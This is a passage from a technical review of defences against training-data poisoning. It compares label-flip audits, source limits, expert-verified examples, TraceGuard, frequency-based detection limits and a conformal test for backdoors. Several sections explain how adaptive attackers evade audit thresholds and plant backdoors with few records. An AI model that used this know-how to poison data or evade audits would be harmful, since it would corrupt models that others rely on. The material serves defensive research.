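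### Two audits of flipped labels

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied adaptive attackers who plant a backdoor by changing training labels but not images. The attack, FLIP, dates from 2023 and changes the labels that do most to make the model respond to a trigger, here a faint wave pattern laid over a test image.

The attackers flipped 1,500 (3%) of the 50,000 training labels in CIFAR-10, the photo dataset used earlier to test confident learning. In the truck→deer attack, they wanted the model to label a truck as a deer when the trigger was present. It did so 99.7% of the time, and its accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 92.6% to 89.5%.

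Both of their main audits begin by turning each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images lie close together. The neighbourhood audit finds an image's 20 nearest neighbours, and its score is

number of neighbours with a different label / 20.

The prototype audit averages the images that carry each label to get a prototype for the class. Its score is

similarity to the best-matching prototype − similarity to the prototype of the given label.

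An image labelled deer scores high if it looks much more like the average truck than the average deer. Flipped labels also distort these class averages, or prototypes, so a trimmed version calculates each class's average, drops the 20% of images furthest from it, and then recalculates the average from the rest.

The numbers must come from a source that the attacker can't influence. When Dey and Islam took them from a network trained on the flipped labels, the neighbourhood audit did little better than guessing on dog→cat, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.546. The network had learned to place the flipped dogs among the cats, which is another case of masking. With DINOv2, a public image model trained without labels, the figure rose to 0.967. A network trained on the correct labels gave 0.995, so supervised training itself was not the problem.

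The study used four measures:

- *Clean accuracy* is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly.
- *Attack success* has the same meaning as for the text filters, but covers only test images from the source class. A model trained on correct labels already does this to 6.1% of dogs in dog→cat, but only 0.1% of trucks in truck→deer.
- *AUROC*, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen flipped label scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one.
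- *AUPRC* is the area under the precision-recall curve. Guessing gives 0.03 here, because 3% of the labels are flipped.

The next table shows the results on dog→cat when the attacker ignored the audits and each method deleted 2,728 images. Without deletion, the attack succeeded 94.7% of the time.

| Method | AUROC | AUPRC | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood audit | 0.967 | 0.348 | 90.5% | 53.6% |
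| Prototype audit, trimmed | 0.951 | 0.727 | 92.0% | 25.7% |
| Confident learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 90.6% | 67.3% |

The prototype audit had the lowest AUROC but protected the model best. AUROC covers the whole ranking, while deletion affects only the top. Most of the ranking consists of correct labels that every method ranks low. AUPRC is more sensitive to the top, but it isn't fully reliable either. A variant of the neighbourhood audit beat the original on both measures, yet left a slightly stronger attack on both class pairs tested. Dey and Islam conclude that researchers should judge an audit by retraining the model on the data it keeps.

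### When the attacker knows the audit

Dey and Islam then gave the attacker the defender's image features, scoring code and threshold. FLIP already rates how useful each flip would be, so the constrained attack only has to exclude every flip that scores above the defender's threshold and keep the most useful of the rest.

The prototype audit, which had done best until then, was the first to fail. When the attacker targeted it on dog→cat, it found only 1.4% of the flipped labels, while the neighbourhood audit found 58.5% of them. The neighbourhood audit is also harder to evade. At one threshold setting, the attacker could place 579 flips that passed the prototype audit but only 5 that passed the neighbourhood audit. Dey and Islam attribute this to the neighbourhood audit's coarse score, which can take only 21 values, so an attacker can't get below the threshold in small steps.

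This suggests that auditing with a method the attacker didn't target is an easy defence. In a test of this, each attack was paired with each audit, 5% of the data was deleted and the model was retrained three times. The table shows the average attack success on dog→cat.

| Audit the attacker targeted | Defender uses neighbourhood audit | Defender uses prototype audit |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood | 13.8% | 15.8% |
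| Prototype | 22.2% | 24.2% |

Switching audits brought no visible gain. It made results two points worse against the attacker who targeted the neighbourhood audit and two points better against the other attacker, an improvement that could be due to chance, given only three runs. The neighbourhood audit did about two points better against both attackers, so the choice of audit may matter slightly, but not because it surprises the attacker.

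Deleting flagged data still lowered attack success by 4 to 5 points, whichever audit the attacker had targeted. Having to stay below the audit's threshold lowered it much more, because the attacker had to give up most of the useful flips. The small effect of deletion implies that the constrained attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time even without it, compared with 94.7% for the attack that ignored the audits.

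Catching more flips did not help much either. In this experiment, the neighbourhood audit caught 45.0% of the flips made by the attack on the prototype audit, and the prototype audit caught 28.4%, but the resulting models differed by only about two points.

These figures probably overstate how well the defender would do. The attacker could choose which labels to flip but not what to change them to, and did not redesign the attack around the audit. Dey and Islam say that a stronger attacker could choose the new labels and adapt the attack to the audit.

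### Why some class pairs leave no room

How much the attacker loses depends on the two classes. Dey and Islam calculated the score that every image of the source class would get from the neighbourhood audit if it had the target label. They call the images that would score 0.5 or less the stealthy-flip pool. A picture of a dog is in the dog→cat pool only if at least 10 of its 20 nearest neighbours are cats.

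| Class pair | Images in the pool | Attack success, no audit | Attack success after prototype audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck→deer | 0 | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| Car→truck | 72 | 99.4% | 24.6% |
| Cat→dog | 82 | 94.4% | 24.4% |
| Dog→cat | 265 | 94.7% | 24.3% |

The attackers in this table did not try to evade the audit. An adaptive attacker could do no better on truck→deer, because no truck has enough deer among its neighbours to pass as one. Even at a threshold of 0.9, which requires only two deer among the 20 neighbours, the attacker had just eight trucks to choose from, and attack success fell to 1.7%. On dog→cat, tightening the threshold weakened the attack only gradually.

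Of the 90 ordered pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, 29 have an empty pool. Dey and Islam trained models for only one of these, so the claim that an empty pool means safety rests on a single pair. The size of the pool didn't matter once it was above zero, since pools of 72 and 265 allowed equally strong attacks. A defender can't use the pool to screen suspect data, because calculating it requires the correct labels. The DINOv2 features may also work less well on unfamiliar material such as medical scans, which Dey and Islam did not test, because DINOv2 learned from web images that resemble CIFAR-10.

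An attacker can apply the same idea to a table, although the study used only images. The pool would then be the records whose combination of values already occurs with the target label at least half the time. If half the coffee reviews from the app are spam and half are genuine, an attacker can relabel some of them unnoticed. But if a combination of values occurs in hundreds of records and is always spam, relabelling even one of them creates an obvious exception. Combinations that occur only once would again need separate treatment.

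### Limits on who can contribute

The basic weakness of a filter that scores values is that the attacker chooses the values. A limit on how many records each contributor may submit doesn't have this weakness, because changing a record's values doesn't change who sent it.

*Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation* (Kim, 2026) studies tables of records pooled from several sites, such as hospitals, which analysts use to estimate how much a treatment changes an outcome. The audit calculates how far an attacker could shift that estimate by adding at most m records, but it doesn't detect poisoning.

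The analyst first draws up a catalogue of records that would pass routine checks. Kim built one by combining the characteristics of real people in the data with a treatment status and an outcome that was unusually high or low but within the range seen in the data. The analyst then limits the number of records at several levels, for example one per personal profile, one per contributor, four per site and 32 in all.

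The estimate is an average of one score per record. For a treated person, the score is

(μ₁ − μ₀) + (Y − μ₁) / e,

where Y is the actual outcome, μ₁ and μ₀ are the outcomes that a model predicts with and without treatment, and e is the estimated probability that such a person gets treated. (For an untreated person, the second part becomes −(Y − μ₀) / (1 − e).) Dividing by e makes a few people stand in for many, which is useful when treatment is rare in some group, but it also gives an attacker a lever.

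Suppose 1,000 records give an estimate of 0.5. An attacker adds one treated person with e = 0.02, a predicted benefit of 0.5 and an outcome 2 below the prediction. The new record's score is 0.5 − 2 / 0.02 = −99.5, which lowers the estimate to about 0.4.

If the prediction models stay fixed, a simple greedy algorithm finds the worst case. It sorts the catalogue by how far each record would move the estimate, goes down the list, and accepts every record that doesn't break a limit. Kim proves that this gives the exact maximum for any number of added records if the limits are nested, with contributors inside sites and sites inside the network. The proof doesn't cover a contributor who works at several sites.

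In practice, analysts refit the models after new records arrive, and refitting absorbs much of the shift. Kim therefore reports both figures. The next table comes from 40 simulated networks of 1,600 records each, with eight sites and 20 contributors per site. The attacker could add up to 5%, or 80 records, unless a stricter limit applied.

| Limits in force | Worst shift, models fixed | Largest shift found, models refitted | Largest share from one site | Most records from one contributor |
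|---|---|---|---|---|
| One record per profile | 4.47 | 0.605 | 36.9% | 5 |
| Also 32 records in all | 2.62 | 0.578 | 20.3% | 3 |
| Also four per site | 1.84 | 0.558 | 12.5% | 3 |
| Also one per contributor | 1.79 | 0.552 | 12.5% | 1 |

With the models fixed, the full set of limits cut the worst shift by 60%, but after refitting, the reduction was only 8.8%. The limits worked as intended, holding the attacker to at most 32 records and each contributor to one, but those 32 records could still do nearly as much harm as 80.

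Source limits therefore constrain attackers in a way that scores don't, but they cap the number of bad records, not the damage each one does. They also require authenticated contributors, as Kim's simulation assumes, because someone who can open 20 accounts gets 20 quotas. Kim did not run a statistical filter alongside the limits, so the study can't show which works better. It does show that plausible records are enough for an attack, because everything in the catalogue would pass routine checks.

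Spreading the attack over different profiles worked better here than copying one record, unlike in the experiments by Koh and colleagues. In a separate simulation with 2% added records, the spread attack shifted the refitted estimate by 0.45, while repeating the single worst record shifted it by 0.28. The refitted models learned to predict the repeated record. A rule against duplicates would not have stopped the spread attack.

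Kim also applied the audit to real data on 1,566 people, where the estimated weight gain from quitting smoking was 3.40 kg over ten years. Adding sixteen records, or 1%, could lower the estimate to 2.06 kg or raise it to 4.88 kg. By adding 5%, an attacker could lower it to about 0.04 kg. Records added at random had almost no effect in the simulations, so testing an analysis with random errors is a poor way to judge its resistance to deliberately chosen ones.

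Capping the weight of each record helped more than limiting the sources did, though the two were tested in different simulations. Where treatment was very rare for some people and the attacker added 2%, capping the weight 1/e (and its counterpart for untreated people) at 3 reduced the typical error under attack from 1.37 to 0.22. The cap also slightly improved the estimate on clean data, but Kim warns that this may not hold when the outcome model is wrong. On the smoking data, a cap of 5 only reduced the effect of 16 records to 1.12–1.21 kg.

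### A few examples checked by hand

Defenders can also use information that the attacker doesn't have. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of images that an expert has inspected. The default set for CIFAR-10 has 22 images, with two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two confirmed as poisoned.

SAGE compares every other training image with these 22, using a network trained on a separate collection of photographs. Each verified image gets a weight that grows steeply with its similarity to the image under test. The score is

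total weight of the poisoned examples / total weight of all 22,

and SAGE deletes the image if the score is at least 0.5. It fits no parameters to the verified set, which would be far too small for that.

The attacks change an image's pixels slightly and, like BITE, keep its correct label. Three of them make the model misclassify one chosen image. In every CIFAR-10 setting, SAGE found an average of at least 480 of the 500 images poisoned by these three attacks, which then succeeded in at most 5% of trials. SAGE deleted 1.5 to 2.0% of the training set, and between 35% and 51% of the deleted images were clean.

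SAGE did less well against four backdoor attacks, in which 1% of the training images were poisoned:

| Attack | Success without defence | Success after SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 27.2% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 34.0% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 46.2% |

None of these attacks was designed to evade SAGE. Han and colleagues describe how an adaptive attacker could try, by making poisoned images less like the verified poisoned ones or more like the verified clean ones. They argue that this is difficult, partly because the network that measures similarity was trained on different data. Their argument gives some reason for optimism, but it is not a measured result. An attacker might train a similar network on the same public photographs. The attacker's larger problem is that they must place the poisoned images before the expert chooses which images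 to inspect.

The verified set may take more work to build than its size suggests. If 1% of the images are poisoned, an expert who inspects them at random has to check about 200 to come across two poisoned ones. With 250 poisoned records in a million, the expert would have to check about 8,000. Han and colleagues also cite a study in which professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisoned images of this kind. The method makes more sense after an incident, when investigators already have a few confirmed examples.

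### Agreement between several rankings

A defender can also look for a pattern that the attacker can't remove without weakening the attack. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *TraceGuard* that a small set of poisoned examples has to repeat a pattern often and consistently enough to change what a model learns. They looked for signs of this repetition in collections of images paired with text.

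TraceGuard calculates six features for each pair:

- how similar its text is to the texts of the most similar images
- how similar its image is to the images of the most similar texts
- whether going from image neighbours to text neighbours leads to the same examples as going the other way round
- how much similarity drops between the image neighbours and their texts, or the reverse
- how often its most common phrase occurs in the whole collection
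- how much better its text fits the texts of similar images after the most suspicious phrase is removed

The phrase count is an ordinary frequency test. The other tests compare two kinds of content, as a contingency table compares two fields, but they use similarity instead of exact matches.

Genuine examples often look odd on one of these features, so TraceGuard combines the six features into five rankings and counts how many rankings place an example near the top. It uses that agreement to choose one ranking, sets the cutoff from the data, and then refines the selection by looking for shared phrases. The defender doesn't have to know how much of the data is poisoned.

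Across 19 combinations of attack and model, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. In 13 of the 19, the attack's success rate after retraining was at most 1%. At the same removal rates, filtering a million examples, 250 of them poisoned, would remove 246 poisoned examples and about 54,000 clean ones.

Li and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the method completely, and report that some adaptive attacks caused detection to fail. Their theory allows for this, because it holds that an attack must influence the model to succeed, but treats the appearance of that influence in these six features as a prediction to test rather than a guarantee. TraceGuard also deleted examples from collections that contained no poison.

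## How little contamination any frequency test can detect

A defender can't lower a filter's threshold indefinitely, because the counts in untampered data also vary by chance. If bad records change the counts by less than this chance variation, no test based only on those counts can reliably detect them.

### Why more records can hide in more data

The invented dataset from the discussion of associative poisoning has 10,000 records and two unrelated features, which occur in 30% and 20% of them. About 600 records should have both. By chance, that number typically differs from 600 by about 18, the standard deviation √(10,000 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.8). An attacker who keeps both features' totals fixed adds one record with both features for every two records altered, so altering 20 records raises the count by only 10.

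The more pairs of fields an analyst checks, the larger a rise in co-occurrence must be to stand out. Fifty fields form 1,225 pairs, and about 61 of those would look suspicious by chance at the usual 5% significance level, even if no two fields were related. The Bonferroni correction divides that 5% by the number of pairs, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm to at most 5%.

The corrected chi-squared threshold of 16.8 amounts to 4.1 standard deviations. The count must therefore rise by about 75, which takes 150 altered records. The same arithmetic for larger datasets gives the following figures, none of which come from a published experiment:

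| Records in dataset | Standard deviation of the count | Altered records that reach the threshold | Share of dataset | Chi-squared from 250 altered records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 18 | 150 | 1.5% | 46.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 183 | 1,500 | 0.15% | 0.47 |
| 100,000,000 | 1,833 | 15,000 | 0.015% | 0.005 |

The detection threshold, in altered records, is about 1.5 times the square root of the total number of records. If the dataset is 100 times larger, the threshold is ten times higher, but it is only a tenth as large as a share of the data. A test catches an attack exactly at the threshold only about half the time, because chance can push the count above or below it. For the test to catch an attack nine times out of ten, about 200 records in 10,000 would have to be altered, or 2,000 in a million.

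Correcting for the number of pairs tested raises the smallest detectable contamination, but only slowly as pairs are added. An analyst who already knew which pair to check could detect 72 altered records in 10,000, while one who had to test every pair among 50 fields would need 150. With 500 fields, and so about a hundred times as many pairs, the number rises only to 186.

Detection gets easier as the dataset grows if an attack has to alter a fixed share of the records, because chi-squared grows with the dataset. It gets harder if the attack needs a fixed number of records, like the roughly 250 documents in the backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues. In this example, 250 altered records would fall below the threshold in any dataset with more than about 28,000 records.

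The comparison is only suggestive, because those experiments used running text, not records with categorical fields. A backdoor trigger is also usually rare, but the two features in this example are common. If a combination of values should occur 10 times in a million records, 250 extra occurrences would be obvious. To hide 250 extra records at the same threshold, the attacker would need a combination that already occurs about 3,700 times. A model learns less from each poisoned record when the combination is already that common, so the attacker would probably need more than 250.

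### Comparing a suspect dataset with a clean one

The calculation assumes that the two features are unrelated in clean data. For real fields, the analyst must learn how they are normally related, and suspect data can't reliably show this. *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (2026) proves an extreme version of this problem for systems controlled using recorded measurements. An attacker can make the altered measurements identical to an untampered dataset, so nobody can be certain of detecting the attack from the data alone, even if they know the maximum number of corrupted measurement channels. The defender needs a further assumption, such as a long enough period without an attack.

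A clean reference dataset can provide the normal counts, but those counts also vary by chance. If the reference is the same size as the suspect dataset, the minimum number of altered records that a test can detect in the example rises from 150 to about 210.

Donoho and Kipnis (2020), in *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables*, study the smallest difference a test can detect between two datasets summarized as frequency tables. Each table lists counts for the same N categories, which could be words or combinations of field values. Any differences affect only a few categories, and nobody knows which ones.

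They begin with an exact binomial test for each category. Suppose a word occurs x times in the suspect corpus and y times in a reference of the same size. If the word is equally common in both, each of the x + y occurrences is as likely to be in one corpus as in the other, like the result of a coin toss. The P-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the actual one:

π(x, y) = Pr( |Bin(x + y, ½) − (x + y)/2| ≥ |x − (x + y)/2| ),

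where Bin(x + y, ½) is the number of heads in x + y tosses. (The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round, but its proofs use the correct direction.) For samples of different sizes, the ½ becomes the first sample's share of the combined total.

A word that occurs 15 times in the suspect corpus and 5 times in the reference has a P-value of 0.041. In a test of 10,000 words, chance alone produces hundreds of results like that, so one of them is not evidence of contamination. After a Bonferroni correction, a word with 20 occurrences could be flagged only if all 20 were in the same corpus.

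### Adding up weak evidence

The Bonferroni test checks only whether the smallest P-value is small enough, while Higher Criticism checks whether there are too many small P-values, even if none is remarkable by itself.

The name comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told his students about a young researcher who ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level. A senior colleague pointed out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed measuring the gap between the actual and expected share of significant tests, in standard deviations:

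√250 × (11/250 − 0.05) / √(0.05 × 0.95) = −0.43.

A score of 2 or more would suggest that the tests as a whole had found something. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, extended this from the 5% level to a whole range of levels. Sort the N P-values from smallest to largest and call the i-th one π₍ᵢ₎. The Higher Criticism statistic is

HC = maximum over i of √N × (i/N − π₍ᵢ₎) / √(π₍ᵢ₎(1 − π₍ᵢ₎)),

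where i usually runs over the smallest 5 or 10% of the P-values in the version for two tables. For example, if 150 of 10,000 P-values are below 0.01, where chance would give 100, the score at that point is about 5.

Taking a maximum makes high scores more likely by chance, so Tukey's threshold of 2 is too low. The smallest few P-values can also produce very large scores by chance. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) therefore recommends a version that ignores any P-value below 1/N. In its simulations with 125,000 tests and no real effect, this version exceeded 3.3 in 5% of runs and 4.0 in 1%.

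### The line between detectable and undetectable

To find the limits of the test, Donoho and Kipnis assume that the differences are both rare and weak. Two numbers describe them:

- β sets how rare they are. About N^(1−β) of the N categories differ, half of them too common and half too rare.
- r sets how strong they are. In each affected category, the expected count changes by about √(2r log N) standard deviations, where log is the natural logarithm and the standard deviation is the square root of the expected count.

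The size of the change applies when every category has a high expected count compared with log N. In that case, the boundary is

ρ(β) = 2(β − ½) for β from ½ to ¾,

ρ(β) = 2(1 − √(1 − β))² for β from ¾ to 1.

As the tables grow, a Higher Criticism test with a suitable threshold becomes certain to give the right answer if r is above ρ(β), and no better than guessing if r is below it. This sudden change is called a phase transition.

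Suppose there are 100,000 categories, each with an expected count of 100, so each table of counts describes about 10 million records. With β = 0.6, about 100 categories differ, and the boundary is at r = 0.2. The table shows one point on each side of the boundary.

| | Below the boundary | At the boundary | Above the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Change in each affected category | 15 records | 21 records | 40 records |
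| Records moved between categories, in total | 760 | 1,070 | 2,000 |

By chance, about 6 of the 100,000 categories would have a P-value below 0.00006. At r = 0.7, about 12 affected categories would also fall below that threshold, which gives a score of about 4.9 and a clear alarm. At r = 0.1, the affected categories would add less than one on average, too few to notice.

The boundary describes what happens as the tables grow without limit, and even 100,000 categories is far from that limit. At r = 0.3, which is above the boundary, the expected score in this example is still below 1 at every level. Donoho and Kipnis report that their simulations with 100,000 categories support the curve, but they looked for the point where the test's detection rate first exceeded its false alarm rate, which is a weak standard. Donoho and Jin warned in 2004 that the sample sizes needed close to the boundary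 can become enormous.

Higher Criticism beats Bonferroni only when the differences are fairly widespread. At β = 0.6, Higher Criticism needs r to be above 0.2, while Bonferroni needs it to be above 0.27. When β is ¾ or more (about 18 affected categories or fewer in this example), the two tests have the same boundary.

A larger reference also helps detection. If it is so large that the normal counts are practically known, the boundary halves, from r = 0.2 to r = 0.1 in the example. The attacker then reaches the boundary after changing each affected category by only about 15 records instead of 21.

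When most categories have low counts, the boundary is higher. At β = 0.6 it is about 0.48, although r then measures added records rather than standard deviations. A large reference makes more difference here. Donoho and Kipnis cite a result by Arias-Castro and Wang which implies that the boundary disappears if the normal rates are known exactly, because even a few occurrences of a value that should almost never appear are strong evidence.

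For high counts, no test based on these per-category P-values can do better than the curve. Donoho and Kipnis know of no such result for low counts, and they suspect that Higher Criticism isn't the best possible method when the counts are very low. The limit also doesn't apply to an analyst who knows which categories an attacker would change, or who counts other combinations of fields.

### Detecting contamination without finding the records

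Even above the boundary, an alarm is little help in locating the problem. In the example with r = 0.7, about 18 categories had P-values below 0.00006. Roughly 6 of these were false alarms, and 88 of the 100 affected categories were not among the 18. If one of the 18 really had gained records, about 40 of its 140 records would be extra, but there would be no way to tell which ones from the counts. If it had lost records, there would be no extra records to delete.

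The 2004 paper divides the possible combinations of rarity and strength into three regions. In the first, no test can detect the differences. In the second, a test can detect that differences exist but can't reliably locate them. The differences are strong enough to locate and measure only in the third.

A recent study of scientific writing shows how much a frequency test can reveal about a corpus without classifying individual documents. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) examined 1.19 million open-access biomedical papers for 379 words that language models tend to overuse. They took each word's trend over 2018 to 2022, almost all of it before the release of ChatGPT, and extended it to estimate how often people would be using the word now.

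By that estimate, the word "these" should have appeared in 33% of abstracts in December 2025, but it appeared in 50%. Even if every abstract written with a language model's help contained the word, at least

(0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 25%

of abstracts must have had such help. Counting abstracts that contain any of a larger set of words gives a higher estimate, 68%. For full papers the estimate is 89%.

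None of this identifies a particular paper, since many people write "these" without help. The method is also too imprecise to detect small amounts of contamination. In simulations with 100,000 documents a year, its estimates were within 2 percentage points of the truth, so they could be off by up to 2,000 documents.

The study also shows how a clean reference can become less reliable over time. People may pick up language models' vocabulary from reading it, or deliberately avoid it, and either would make the old trend a worse guide. Holzwarth and colleagues think these effects are smaller and slower than those of direct editing, but they concede that the extrapolation becomes less reliable each year.

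### The claim that effective poisoning is always detectable

Small changes can disappear in the noise, yet *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) claims to prove that any effective poisoning attack can be detected in data with a fixed list of labels.

Their method compares two models, one trained on clean data and the other on suspect data, using conformal prediction. For a given input, each model assigns every possible label a p-value. This is roughly the share of known examples that fit the model no better than the input would with that label. A low p-value means the label looks wrong. The labels with p-values above a chosen threshold form the model's prediction set.

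The definition of "effective" has two conditions. Suppose an attacker wants spam that contains a trigger to pass as genuine. For a small number r, such as 0.05:

1. The clean model must give "genuine" a p-value below r, and also below the p-value it gives the correct label.
2. The suspect model must give "genuine" a p-value above r, and every other label a value of r or less.

The Conformal Separability Test takes the smaller of the two models' p-values for each label, then the largest of these numbers. If the result is no higher than the threshold, the models have no acceptable label in common and the test flags the input. Here are two invented reviews, both really spam:

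| Review | Label | Clean model | Suspect model | Smaller value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With trigger | Spam | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| With trigger | Genuine | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| Without trigger | Spam | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Without trigger | Genuine | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The results are 0.02 for the review with the trigger and 0.55 for the other, so a threshold of 0.05 flags only the first.

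This definition makes it easy to prove that the test catches the attack. An attack counts as effective only if the clean model rejects the attacker's label and the suspect model accepts only that label, which is the disagreement the test detects. Without an attack, this disagreement occurs less than 9.75% of the time at a threshold of 0.05, provided the two datasets are independent and the order of the records in each carries no information.

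An attack can succeed in the ordinary sense without meeting this definition. The researchers trained models on CIFAR-10 photographs and on GTSRB, a set of traffic signs, after adding a small patch to some of the images. They then tested 500 new images with the patch and 500 without it. At a threshold of 0.05 the results were:

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Attack success | Patched images missed | False alarms |
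|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.002% | 69.0% | 48.0% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 97.6% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 100.0% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| GTSRB | 0.002% | 1.5% | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| GTSRB | 0.01% | 87.8% | 27.5% | 0.2% |
| GTSRB | 1% | 100.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |

The test mostly misses attacks that don't work, so those misses do little harm. But with 1% of the traffic signs poisoned, lowering the threshold to 0.01 raised the share of missed images from 1.7% to 14.3%, even though the attack succeeded almost every time. The percentages also understate how many images were poisoned, because the researchers chose new images to patch in every round of training. On CIFAR-10, 0.002% is one image per round, or up to 200 different images over the 200 rounds.

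They also tried Witches' Brew, an attack that slightly alters training images, without changing their labels, so that the model misclassifies one chosen image, which the attacker leaves unaltered. The researchers poisoned 1.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained 100 pairs of clean and poisoned models. The attack succeeded in 35% of the trials. With a threshold of 0.15, the test missed 9% of the attacked images and raised false alarms on 3% of clean ones. The paper says this reduces the attack's success rate to 3.5%, though 9% of 35% is closer to 3.2%.

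At these rates, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be real if one input in 4,000 were an attacked image.

### What the defender needs

The test requires a dataset known to be clean, a model trained on it, a model trained on the suspect data, and an input on which the attack works. The researchers had such inputs because they had planned the attacks themselves. A defender who runs only ordinary reviews through both models may see no disagreement.

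The defender could get such inputs by holding back part of the suspect data before training. But if 250 of a million records contain the trigger, a random 1% of the data would include only two or three of them. The defender could also run the test on every input once the model is in use, but that would check inputs for triggers rather than clean the training data.

This explains how both results can be true. Suppose somebody poisons 250 of a million reviews in a way that barely changes any count the retailer checks. Comparing the two tables would reveal nothing. But if a model trained on those reviews learns the backdoor, it will disagree with the clean model on a review with the trigger. Training turns a faint pattern in the data into a large difference in behaviour, which the Conformal Separability Test measures.

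Donoho and Kipnis's limit assumes that the evidence is weak in every category of the table and that the analyst doesn't know which categories to check. A backdoor doesn't always meet these conditions. Records that share a rare trigger stand out in any table that counts that combination of values, though they can stay hidden in a table that counts fewer fields together. Neither paper tested whether an attack could work while staying below the limit in every table a defender might reasonably check.

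Esfandiari and colleagues' guarantee depends on the clean data and on their definition of an effective attack. It covers only attacks that alter existing records, and they leave attacks that add new ones for future work. They don't know how much clean data the test needs, or whether some kinds of poisoning are impossible to detect without clean data.
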